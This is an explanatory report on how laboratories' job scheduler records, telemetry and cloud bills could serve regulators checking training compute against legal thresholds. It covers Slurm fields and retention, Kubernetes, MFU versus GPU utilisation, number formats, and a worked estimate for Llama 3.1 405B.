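# Job logs and compute accounting as evidence for AI oversight

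## Why regulators might want a laboratory's job logs

A job log records who requested each piece of work on a computing centre's machines, how many processors it used, and when it started and stopped. Companies that train large AI models keep these logs because processors are expensive and several teams want them at once. Since 2023, lawmakers in Europe and several American states have imposed legal duties that depend on how much computation went into a model. AI governance researchers have asked how an outsider could check that amount and a company's other claims about its models. Job logs are an obvious place to look, but engineers designed them for other purposes, such as dividing up a budget, and they may not be good enough for a regulator.

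### Clusters, jobs and GPU-hours

A cluster is a large group of AI chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), with a network fast enough for thousands of them to share one calculation. To use it, a researcher submits a job, which is a program and a request such as "2,048 chips for up to three days". Software called the scheduler determines when the job starts and on which machines. When the job ends, the scheduler saves a job record, which lists the owner, the chips allocated, the start and end times, and the outcome (finished, cancelled or failed).

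The natural unit for adding up these records is the GPU-hour, which is one chip allocated for one hour, whether or not it did useful work. Ten thousand chips allocated for ninety days come to 21.6 million GPU-hours. Regulators instead count floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares a FLOP total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, and Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* remarks that even official documents confuse the total with the speed.

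If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a round figure for a modern AI chip, then one GPU-hour is 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP and the ninety-day run above comes to about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The speed is an assumption, because an ordinary job record shows the hours used but not how many operations the chips performed each second.

Clusters do two broad kinds of work for a model. The first is training, which sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training usually begins with pre-training on a very large body of data and continues with fine-tuning on narrower data and with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model according to scores for its outputs. A long training run is seldom a single job, because chips fail. The program regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights so far, and after a failure a new job continues from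 the latest checkpoint. Training one model may therefore produce hundreds of job records.

Inference is the use of a trained model to produce answers. A single answer takes far less computation than training, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that total inference compute for a widely used system can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude. The same chips can run both training and inference, and the scheduler may record both in the same form.

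Laboratories began keeping these records for their own use. At an assumed two dollars per GPU-hour, the ninety-day run costs about $43 million, and a finance department will want to know which team spent it. Managers need past usage to judge whether the next run fits on the cluster. Engineers need the list of machines a job ran on to find out why it failed. These uses make the records better evidence, because people inside the company depend on them and have reason to notice gross errors. But they also limit how detailed the records are and how long they are kept. An entry that says only "research" can be enough for a budget, and an engineer looking for a faulty machine doesn't need the log from three years ago.

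### What outsiders want to know

The question with the clearest legal weight is how much compute was used to train a given model. Job records show how many chips ran and for how long, so an analyst can estimate the FLOP used. The main uncertainty is which of the logged jobs to count toward that model. For example, the developer may have abandoned several early attempts, started from a checkpoint that other models share, or trained on text that another model generated.

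Outsiders also ask which models a company uses internally, and for what. A model can do a great deal of work inside the company that built it before anyone outside hears of it. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In Europe, Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the EU AI Act may cover models that a company never releases. Records of inference jobs can show which models are used internally, and by whom, if they name the checkpoint that each job loaded and the team that ran it. They are weaker evidence of purpose, because a research team might use a model for a month to write code, answer questions or produce training data for the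 next model, and the job record can look the same in each case.

Third, regulators might want to check whether the company's own statements are true. The company may say that a model stayed below a legal threshold, that safety research received a certain share of its chips, or that it paused a training run in August. Compute accounting, which means adding up chip use and assigning it to teams, projects, models or purposes, could support or contradict any of these statements. SB 53 forbids developers to mislead in any material way about the catastrophic risks their frontier models pose or how they manage those risks. It also forbids large developers to mislead in this way about their compliance with their published safety frameworks. Statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds are exempt. On that wording, a false compute figure would be unlawful only if it misled people about one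 of those subjects. Regulators might also doubt the records, because the company that made the statements wrote them.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists classifying and verifying computing workloads among the field's unsolved problems. Classifying a workload means identifying what kind of work a set of chips is doing, and verifying it means checking a claim about that work.

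### The legal thresholds

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which places it in the class of models with systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 51*). According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, the provider of such a model must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Commission's enforcement powers, including fines of up to 3% of global turnover, took effect on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

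Notification can be due before training has finished. A provider must notify within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of it becoming known that the model will. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, which reproduces the Act's explanatory text, explains that this is because training takes considerable planning, including "the upfront allocation of compute resources". Chip reservations are therefore relevant to the European rule, as well as logs of what ran on the chips.

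California set its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a model above that threshold or has begun training one intending to exceed it. The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue, together with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

New York and Illinois adopted California's threshold of 10^26 operations for frontier models. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word, along with the internal-use summaries and the ban on false statements. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.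 Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and is the first of the three states' laws to require independent audits. Its threshold appears in the engrossed bill, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

In the GPU-hours of the earlier example, the European threshold is about 7 million and the American one is about 70 million. The ninety-day run on ten thousand chips exceeds the first but falls well short of the second. The same is true of Meta's Llama 3 405B, whose training compute the Austrian regulator RTR puts at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, according to Digital Magazin.

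The laws also differ in which computation they count. The European total is cumulative and includes pre-training, synthetic data generation (the use of a model to produce training data) and fine-tuning, and Commission guidelines give a formula for it. The state definitions cover the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but don't mention synthetic data. A company could therefore correctly report different totals for the same model to European and California regulators. Anyone calculating a total from job records needs to know which law it is for.

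SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the Act's definitions. The department must consider, among other things, whether a definition is "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". The legislature adopted the 10^26 threshold without settling how an outsider would confirm that a model had crossed it.

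The United States came close to adopting a federal reporting system. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 contained what *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls the first living example of a compute threshold. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule under the order that would have required companies to report large training runs and large clusters every quarter. The department had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a more recent federal order sets up a voluntary regime for frontier models and leaves the compute figure to the director of the National Security Agency.

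### Why compute, and what the critics say

Lawmakers would rather regulate dangerous capabilities directly, but nobody can measure those before a model exists, so compute serves as a stand-in. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, developers can estimate the amount before training starts, and the cost of large runs keeps universities and small firms out of scope. Erben and colleagues add that third parties such as cloud providers might be able to verify the figure without seeing proprietary information. This last advantage is the least secure because it depends on someone having records that an outsider can trust.

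Critics object first that the relationship between compute and capability changes over time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. At that rate, there would be four doublings in three years, and a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would match one that had needed 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP three years earlier. A fixed compute threshold would then miss efficient models that are as capable as the ones it was meant to catch. Capabilities also emerge unevenly as compute increases. Early versions of GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, and performance rose well above chance only at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP, though some researchers attribute such jumps to the way the tests are scored.

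According to Erben and colleagues, the link between pre-training compute and capability is weakening as developers get more from computation at answer time, synthetic data and self-play, in which a model learns from its own attempts. Frequent updates also make it harder to say where one model ends and the next begins.

Another complaint is that the thresholds will soon cover too many models. Erben and colleagues recommend using them to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the European threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. France and Germany had pressed for a higher threshold the year before. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*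 that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision together with a way for providers to rebut the presumption. The American threshold covers fewer models for now, but Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

Defenders of compute thresholds concede much of this. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny and should be updated as the technology changes. The European Commission's *Recital 111* likewise says that the European threshold should be adjusted over time and supplemented with benchmarks. The criticism seems stronger against a fixed threshold than against counting compute. A rule that covered the compute used to answer queries, or for self-play, would require more information from job records than a rule about pre-training does.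 If compute stopped predicting capability altogether, the training total would lose most of its legal relevance, but regulators would still want to know which models a company runs internally and whether its public statements are true.

### Accuracy, completeness and integrity

Suppose a company reports that six million GPU-hours went into a model, when the true figure is eight million. At the rate used earlier, the reported hours amount to 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold, while the true total is about 1.15 × 10^25, just over it.

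The missing two million hours could have several explanations. A team may have labelled a long fine-tuning job "evaluation", so nobody counted it as training. The log then lacks accuracy, which requires each entry to state what happened. The jobs may instead have run on a rented cluster with its own scheduler, while the company produced only the log from its own building. Every entry in that log may be correct, but the log lacks completeness, which requires an entry for every job that ran. Or the scheduler may have recorded the jobs correctly and someone changed the project codes afterwards. The log then lacks integrity, which requires entries to stay as first written.

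Accuracy, completeness and integrity overlap, since a later edit leaves a log inaccurate and a later deletion leaves it incomplete. But each needs a different check. To test accuracy, an investigator compares an entry with other evidence from the job, such as its checkpoints or the power its machines drew. To test completeness, the investigator needs a total from outside the log, such as the number of chips the company owns or rents, to compare with logged use, idle time and downtime. Tamper-evident logs address integrity by making later changes or deletions detectable, but they don't show whether an entry was true when it was written.

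Erben and colleagues make a similar distinction between verifying the compute a company declares and verifying that it has no undeclared runs. The methods they discuss include comparing two independent estimates of a model's compute, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large clusters. Comparing estimates only helps with a run somebody already knows about. A run left out of the company's log has no entry to examine, so finding it requires an employee who speaks up or a measurement the company does not control.

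## What the records contain and what they leave out

Slurm is a free scheduler used on many research clusters. Its developer, SchedMD, publishes a description of every field the software can store, so Slurm is a convenient example of what an auditor might receive. AI laboratories may use other schedulers or keep fewer fields than Slurm allows. Erben and colleagues note that little is public about AI companies' internal processes, and they relied partly on informal conversations with employees.

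### From submission to archive

Suppose a researcher asks Slurm for 2,048 GPUs for up to three days. If an administrator has switched accounting on, Slurm stores the time of the request, the user, the job's name, the resources requested, the time limit and the full command the researcher typed. The command usually just launches a script. That script may be the only part of the record that names a dataset or a checkpoint, but according to SchedMD's *sacct*, the manual for the tool that prints job records, Slurm keeps a copy only if an administrator has chosen to store scripts.

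Every job also has an account, which is a label for the budget it draws on. Accounts can be nested, and SchedMD's *Accounting and Resource Limits* gives the example of chemistry and physics accounts under a science account. An administrator can restrict each user to certain accounts, but Slurm doesn't enforce this by default. If a researcher doesn't name an account, Slurm assigns the job to a default one, whatever the job is for.

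When enough chips are free, Slurm starts the job and records the start time, the list of machines and the resources allocated. The recorded resources may not include GPUs. SchedMD's *Trackable RESources (TRES)* lists what Slurm tracks by default, including processors, memory, energy and machines, but an administrator has to add GPUs. Ole (2021), in *sacct cannot print GPU usage information*, told Slurm's support desk that he could see the GPU assigned to a running job but could not find it in the database. The support desk replied that his site had to configure Slurm to record it.

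Recording the type of GPU requires a further setting, and the type matters because chips differ greatly in speed. *GPU accounting for AllocTRES is missing GPU subtype for some jobs* (Dockendorf, 2020) describes two jobs that ran on the same machine under an older version of Slurm. The record for one gave the chip type, while the other showed only that the job had one GPU. An auditor can work out the missing type from the list of machines a job ran on, if the company kept an inventory of what each machine contained at the time. This also gives the number of chips, but only for jobs that occupied whole machines.

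While a job runs, Slurm can also sample how busy the hardware is. For GPUs, this requires a version of Slurm built with the chip maker's monitoring library. In *Usage gathering for GPUs*, Samuel (2023) shared a record from the Perlmutter supercomputer that showed average GPU utilisation of 76%. Another administrator in the same discussion had built Slurm with the library but still got no figures. Utilisation is easy to mistake for the share of a chip's peak speed that a job reaches.

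When a job ends, Slurm records its end time, exit code and state. "Completed" means that every process finished without reporting an error. Other states cover jobs that a user cancelled and jobs that ran out of time, lost their machines to another job, or stopped because a machine failed. None of these states shows whether the job produced useful weights or whether anyone kept them.

Slurm's controller, the program that manages the cluster, normally passes these records to a separate database program. If that program stops responding, the controller holds the records in a queue. SchedMD warns that the queue can fill up during a long outage, and the controller then starts dropping records. A job can therefore be missing from the database even though nobody deleted it.

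### One record, field by field

The record below is invented, but the field names are Slurm's own.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| JobID | 730214 | The job's number, which stays the same if Slurm restarts the job |
| Cluster | north | The cluster that ran the job |
| User | mlee | The login name that submitted it |
| Account | pretrain | The budget it draws on |
| WCKey | research | An optional label for grouping jobs across accounts |
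| JobName | run7_main | A name, usually the researcher's choice |
| Submit | 2026-03-04T09:10:00 | When the job entered the queue |
| Start | 2026-03-04T11:40:00 | When it received its chips |
| End | 2026-03-06T05:40:00 | When it stopped |
| Elapsed | 1-18:00:00 | Running time: one day and 18 hours |
| AllocTRES | cpu=32768, gres/gpu=2048, node=256 | Resources allocated: processors, GPUs and machines |
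| NodeList | n[0001-0256] | The machines it ran on |
| State | NODE_FAIL | A machine failed and ended the job |
| FailedNode | n0117 | The machine that failed |
| Restarts | 1 | The job had already restarted once |

The job held 2,048 GPUs for 42 hours, so this record accounts for 86,016 GPU-hours. The last row shows that at least one more record exists. When Slurm puts a failed job back in the queue, it keeps the job number but resets the submission time and gives the new run its own identifier. By default, sacct prints only the most recent record for each job number.

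Suppose the job ran for 20 hours before the first failure, 42 hours in the record above, and 58 more hours before it finished. Its total would be 245,760 GPU-hours, but the default listing would show only the last run's 118,784, less than half. The earlier runs are still in the database, but sacct shows them only with the option for duplicate records.

SchedMD documents other defaults that shorten the listing. Unless the user asks for more, sacct covers only the current cluster and starts at midnight of the current day. An ordinary user sees only their own jobs. Job numbers restart after reaching a maximum, so two unrelated jobs can share one. A company could overlook any of these details in good faith when preparing an export, so an auditor should ask for the exact command that produced it.

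### Editing and retention

SchedMD lists seven fields that people can change after a job ends. They include the comments, the work key (WCKey in the table) and a second exit code, which users can set to record whether they think the job succeeded. Another is a structured metadata document of up to one megabyte, where a company could store the model, starting checkpoint and dataset for every job. That would answer many of an auditor's questions, but the job's owner can replace the document later.

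The manual is inconsistent about whether the record of allocated resources can be changed. It says those seven fields are the only ones anyone can modify, but it also describes a command for changing the resources recorded for a completed job, with a warning that the original value is permanently lost. Until someone tests the command on the version a company runs, an auditor should assume that an administrator can alter the GPU count. People who control the underlying database may also be able to edit it directly.

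By default, Slurm never deletes job records. Busy sites keep the database manageable with a setting, described in SchedMD's *slurmdbd.conf*, that deletes each record a chosen time after the job ends. Slurm keeps no copy of deleted records unless the administrator also turns on archiving. By default, archives go to the system's temporary directory, which many computers clear when they restart. Totals for each account can outlast the individual records because they have a separate deletion setting.

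The Harvard site configuration that Edmon (2022) posted in *SlurmDB Archive settings?* moves job records from the main database into an archive after six months. If a laboratory did the same, records of the first jobs in a long project could leave the main database before the model's release, and an auditor would have to ask for the archive too.

According to AWS's *defaultPurgeTimeInDays*, Amazon's managed version of Slurm also sets no deletion date by default, but records last only as long as the cluster exists. To keep the records, a company that rents a cluster for one training run needs to copy them before shutting it down.

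### What the scheduler can't see

The scheduler's database can show who held which chips and for how long. It has no dedicated field for the model, the training data or the purpose of the work, and it doesn't count arithmetic operations. The job in the table might have been pre-training a new model, fine-tuning an old one or generating synthetic data.

The account, work key and job name give clues to a job's purpose, but people type them in or leave the default. A name like "run7_main" means very little outside the team that chose it. Researchers also copy old scripts and forget to change the label. Such mistakes would make totals of compute by purpose unreliable even if nobody deliberately mislabelled a job.

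The record also does not separate productive time from time spent waiting for data. Slurm can record energy use, which might help tell them apart, but SchedMD cautions that the figure reflects a job's real consumption only when no other job is using the same machines.

A single job can also contain several pieces of work. A team might reserve 2,048 GPUs for a week, train a model for five days and use the last two to test it. Slurm records each program started through its own launcher as a separate entry, called a job step. If the team starts its programs another way, the whole week may appear as one block.

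### Kubernetes

Many companies run AI training and customer-facing services on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers (programs packaged with the software they need). Its basic unit is the pod, one or more containers that run together on one machine, so a training job on 256 machines usually appears as at least 256 pods.

A large training job can't do useful work until all its pods are running, but a basic Kubernetes set-up may start some of them while the rest wait. Companies therefore add a queueing layer such as Kueue, which holds a job until there is enough quota for all of it. Kueue creates an entry for each job with its queue, the resources requested and the time of admission, similar to the information in a Slurm record.

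Kubernetes differs from Slurm mainly in how long it keeps records, because it has no built-in accounting database like Slurm's. Its entries describe the current state of the cluster, and when a person or a clean-up program deletes a job, its entry is deleted too. Kubernetes also issues short event messages, for example when a pod fails to start, and by default these expire after an hour. An auditor can reconstruct last year's jobs only if the company copied the entries to another system at the time.

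Kubernetes is more flexible about labels. A company can attach as many as it likes and reject any job that doesn't name a model and a project. This would prevent blank entries, but the labels could still be wrong. Records of services that answer queries are harder to interpret, because the same pods may run for weeks and handle requests from dozens of teams. The pod's entry shows how many chips the service held but not which teams used them.

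### Records in other systems

Companies keep other records that can fill some of these gaps. Hardware telemetry measures things such as power draw, temperature and chip activity, often every few seconds, and can show whether a job's chips were busy or idle. The measurements usually identify a machine rather than a project, so an analyst needs the scheduler's records to match them to a job.

Telemetry is also too bulky to keep in full for long. Ten thousand GPUs that each report 20 measurements every ten seconds produce about 1.7 billion numbers a day. Prometheus, a widely used monitoring database, deletes measurements after 15 days unless the operator chooses a longer period. A company may keep hourly averages for much longer, and these would be enough to confirm that a cluster was busy in a particular week.

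Experiment trackers come closest to recording what a training job was for. The training program sends the tracker its settings, often including the model's size and the dataset's name, and then reports its progress as it runs. A tracker may therefore hold the facts that Slurm lacks, but only if the researcher's code sends them, and researchers can usually delete their own runs from the tracker.

Stored checkpoints are evidence that training took place. The size of the files roughly indicates the model's size, and their dates show when the job saved them. A model with 400 billion parameters takes up 800 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and a checkpoint from which training can continue is several times larger. Teams therefore delete most intermediate checkpoints, and an auditor who arrives a year later may find only the final weights.

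An inference gateway is a service that passes requests to models and returns their outputs. Its log can show which model handled a request, who sent it and how much text went in and out. The log is more informative about internal use of models than a job record, but it doesn't cover programs that load a model's weights directly, as a large job generating synthetic data might.

Internal chargeback, the practice of billing teams for the chips they use, produces totals that managers read and dispute, but those totals may not be in GPU-hours. Slurm can calculate a bill from weights for each resource. SchedMD's example uses weights of 1 per processor, 0.25 per gigabyte of memory and 2 per GPU. With those weights, a job using 128 processors, 2,048 gigabytes of memory and eight GPUs would be billed at a rate of 656 units, only 16 of them for the GPUs. If a site sets no weights, Slurm bills by the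 number of processors alone.

Administrators can also discount a job's usage. Slurm multiplies what a job adds to a team's total by a usage factor. According to SchedMD, a factor of 0.5 counts half of the time and a factor of zero counts none. A site might use this to encourage people to run jobs when the cluster is quiet, but an auditor who took the discounted totals for actual chip time would undercount.

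Cloud bills have the advantage that a company other than the AI developer writes them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud providers could act as record keepers for regulators because they already hold billing information and basic technical data on how customers use their hardware. The researchers think this is probably enough to distinguish training a frontier model from other work and to measure how much compute a workload used. Without direct access to a customer's code and data, providers can't currently verify what data it trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test.

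Bills have practical limits too. A customer that reserves chips for a year may pay the same whether the chips are busy or idle. A company with its own data centres may have no outside bill for the work it does there. Heim and colleagues recognise this difficulty and extend their proposal to providers that belong to an AI company or have close ties to one. Records from such a provider would be less independent, however.

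The table compares these records. Apart from the software defaults, the retention periods describe common practice, and companies vary.

| Record | What it shows | What it omits | Who can edit it | How long it usually lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slurm job records | User, account, chips, times, outcome | Model, data, purpose, operations | Users edit some labels; administrators can edit more | No limit by default; some sites set one |
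| Kubernetes and queue entries | Pods, queue, resources requested, labels | Most history, unless copied elsewhere | Users and administrators with access to the project | Until deletion; event messages last an hour by default |
| Hardware telemetry | Power draw and activity of each chip | User, model, purpose | Infrastructure staff | Days or weeks in full detail; averages for longer |
| Experiment trackers | Settings, dataset names, training progress | Programs that don't report to the tracker | Usually the researcher who owns the run | Until someone deletes the run |
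| Checkpoint storage | Size and date of saved weights | Often the job that wrote them | Anyone with write access | Final weights for years; others often for days or weeks |
| Inference gateway logs | Model, caller, amount of text | Programs that bypass the gateway | The team that runs the gateway | Weeks or months, depending on privacy rules |
| Internal chargeback | Totals for each team | Individual jobs; sometimes actual GPU-hours | Finance staff and cluster managers | Years |
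| Cloud bills | Chips rented, dates, cost | Model, purpose, often idle time | The cloud provider | Years, for tax and audit |

### The number of records

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (October 2024) analyses jobs on two large Meta clusters that many teams share. Most jobs were small, and large jobs were the most vulnerable to failure. An auditor of similar clusters would face a long list of mostly small jobs, though newer clusters may have a different mix.

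A hypothetical cluster of 10,000 GPUs that runs 5,000 jobs a day would run 450,000 in ninety days. If 99% of those jobs used eight GPUs for an hour and the other 1% used 512 GPUs for five hours, the large jobs would consume about 11.5 million GPU-hours and the small ones about 3.6 million.

An auditor who started with the largest jobs could cover about three-quarters of the compute by examining 4,500 records. Ignoring the remaining 3.6 million GPU-hours would be unwise, because they amount to about half of the European legal threshold at the rate used earlier. A few thousand small jobs could also matter if they all contributed to the same model.

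Large jobs generate extra records because they fail more often. Assuming each GPU fails once every 50,000 hours on average, a job on ten thousand GPUs will stop about every five hours, or about 432 times in ninety days. A job on eight GPUs would run for about 260 days between failures.

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* proposes a way to estimate the effective training time ratio, the share of a job's time spent on productive training. An auditor also has to group the records of each interrupted job. This is easy when Slurm restarts the job automatically, because the records share a job number. But if an engineer resubmits the job by hand, the new record gets a new number, and a similar name may be the only link to the old record in Slurm.

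## Calculating a model's training compute from job records

After establishing a complete list of the jobs that trained a model, which is often hard, an auditor converts the jobs' chip time into operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two methods for calculating training compute, one based on hardware use and the other on the model's design. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

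### The hardware-based formula

The hardware-based method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, and L is how long they ran, in seconds. H is the peak rate of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is utilisation, the average share of that peak the chips reached. If the number of chips changed during training, the company applies the formula separately to each period in which the number stayed constant, then adds up the results.

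Job records supply the number of chips, N, and the length of each run in seconds, L. The three runs of the invented job 730214 used 245,760 GPU-hours. Multiplying by 3,600 gives 8.8 × 10^8 chip-seconds, which is N × L summed over the runs. A correct GPU-hour total therefore already accounts for any changes in N.

Job records don't supply H, although the chip type helps. The H100, a widely used NVIDIA chip, has a peak rate of 989 trillion FLOP per second (989 TFLOP/s) in BF16, a common 16-bit number format. The peak is different in other formats, and a job record doesn't show which format the job used.

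The job record also doesn't include U, the share of a chip's peak speed that goes to operations the model requires. This share is called model FLOP utilisation (MFU). Erben and colleagues report that it is typically between 20% and 60% in language model training, because chips have to wait for data to move through memory and some calculations can't start until others finish. At 40% MFU, an H100 performs 396 trillion useful operations a second, close to the 4 × 10^14 used in the earlier examples, and the invented job comes to 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

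Someone with just the job records can therefore only give a range. Ten million H100 GPU-hours come to 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP at 20% MFU and 2.1 × 10^25 at 60%, and the European threshold of 10^25 lies between them.

### Checking the result against parameters and tokens

The architecture-based method counts the operations that the model's design requires. For large language models of the ordinary kind, the Commission gives an approximation:

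C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model processed in training. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. The forward pass, in which the model processes the token, takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which calculates how to change each weight, takes about four. This calculation needs no job records, so a company can do it before training starts.

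Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only these active parameters. Erben and colleagues do this, and so does the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). For a model with 600 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active, using the full number would make the estimate 15 times too high.

The formula also leaves out the compute used by attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others in a text. This compute grows with the length of the text and made up about 2% of the total in Beam's pre-training. The Commission says the approximation holds when the number of parameters is well above one-twelfth of the number of tokens in a text. This condition seems to be a mistake, because even for a text of 131,072 tokens the threshold would be only about 11,000 parameters, and every modern language model has far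 more. A company that trains on very long texts should calculate attention compute separately.

Providers may use either method, or another one, if they judge the result to be accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They must also document their assumptions and the uncertainty. If a company reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure could be 1.04 × 10^25, so a report made in good faith and within the margin can put a model on the wrong side of the European threshold.

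### A worked example

Llama 3.1 405B is a 2024 model and no longer close to the frontier, but Meta published the inputs for both methods. Meta's model card gives 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model, reports an MFU between 38% and 43%, depending on the stage of training. At 40%, the hardware-based method gives:

30.84 million × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

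The model has 405 billion parameters, and the card lists more than 15 trillion training tokens. With 15.6 trillion tokens, the second formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same figure as in Meta's paper.

The hardware-based estimate is about 16% higher. Lost time may explain much of the gap. Meta says that more than 90% of the elapsed time was useful training, and its MFU figures appear to describe periods when training was running normally. If the GPU-hours include the lost time, and that was close to 10% of the total, the hardware-based estimate falls to about 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Including attention raises the other estimate to 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, according to Erben and colleagues.

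| Calculation for Llama 3.1 405B | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Detailed count, including attention | 4.06 × 10^25 |
| GPU-hours at 40% MFU | 4.4 × 10^25 |
| GPU-hours at 40% MFU, less 10% for lost time | 4.0 × 10^25 |
| GPU-hours at 98% "GPU utilisation" | 1.1 × 10^26 |

The last row shows what happens when an analyst enters the wrong kind of utilisation.

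The two methods don't always agree so well, even in the Commission's own examples. The guidelines take 370,000 H100 GPU-hours from the model card of an unnamed language model with one billion parameters, assume 50% utilisation, and get 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. By the second formula, a model of that size would have to process about 108 trillion tokens to use that much compute, three times the most used in any other example. The assumed utilisation may be far too high, or the GPU-hours may include other work, such as running a larger model whose outputs the small one learned to imitate.

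### Busy time and arithmetic

The most damaging error is to confuse how often a chip is busy with how much arithmetic it does. NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t*, a page in the manual for its monitoring library, defines GPU utilisation as the percentage of time during which at least one kernel (a program that runs on the GPU) was running. *torch.cuda.utilization* documents the same measure for PyTorch, a library that many AI developers use for training. A chip scores 100% if it runs one small calculation without a break, or if its kernel spends most of its time waiting for data from other chips.

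A healthy training job might show 98% on this measure. Using 98% instead of 40% for Llama 3.1 405B gives about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP from the same logs, which is above California's threshold of 10^26. A regulator who made this mistake would treat the model as a frontier model even though it was trained with less than half the required compute.

The Commission's wording makes the mistake more likely. It defines U as the "average percentage of GPU utilisation", which is almost exactly the label monitoring tools use for busy time. Its examples multiply U by the peak rate and assume 50%, so U clearly means a share of peak performance. But an engineer filling in a form could easily export the number labelled "GPU utilisation". The 76% in the Perlmutter record that Samuel shared is a busy-time figure.

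To calculate MFU, a company needs to know how quickly the model processed its training data. In NVIDIA's instructions for a Llama 3.1 benchmark, MFU is the number of operations in one training step divided by the time the step took, the number of chips and the peak rate of each chip. For most of its training, Llama 3.1 405B processed 16 million tokens per step on 16,384 chips. If a step took six seconds, the MFU was 40%.

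Training programs normally log their step times, but Meta didn't publish them. *Checkmate* (2025), a paper on saving checkpoints, calculates a step time of 4.58 seconds from other published figures, including a rate of 400 TFLOP/s per chip. At that rate, a step that takes 6 × parameters × tokens operations would last about six seconds. Outsiders' estimates from the same public figures can therefore differ by almost a quarter, and a short extract from the training log would show the actual step time.

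Not every large run reaches 40%, and utilization figures from older chips are a poor guide to newer ones. Beam's pre-training reached 21% on NVIDIA B300 chips, or 18% when the average includes the slow periods after restarts. An auditor who assumed 40% would overstate Beam's pre-training compute by more than a factor of two. The B300 has a peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s in BF16, so 18% is 405 TFLOP/s, almost the same useful rate as Meta got from the much slower H100.

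A company that wanted to stay below a threshold would have the opposite incentive and might report a low MFU. For a run of ten million H100 GPU-hours, changing the MFU from 40% to 25% reduces the total from 1.4 × 10^25 to 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Both percentages are plausible, and every job record could be correct with either one. An auditor should therefore ask for the step times behind the MFU, at least for a sample of dates.

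### Number formats

AI chips can work faster with less precise numbers. NVIDIA gives the H100's peak as 989 TFLOP/s in BF16 and 1,979 TFLOP/s in FP8, an 8-bit format. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the precision. Erben and colleagues recommend the same rule. So does the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced models, in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute.

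To apply this rule, an auditor has to know which number format the run used. If a run of 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours used FP8 and reached 35% of the FP8 peak, it performed 7.7 × 10^25 operations. An auditor who applied the same 35% to the BF16 peak would calculate half as many. The training program's settings usually include the format, and an experiment tracker may have saved them.

One run can also mix formats. Erben and colleagues suggest looking only at the matrix multiplications, which account for nearly all the arithmetic. Another mistake is to use the doubled peak that chip makers advertise for calculations that skip a fixed pattern of zeros, since ordinary training doesn't benefit from it. For BF16 on the H100, the doubled figure is also 1,979 TFLOP/s.

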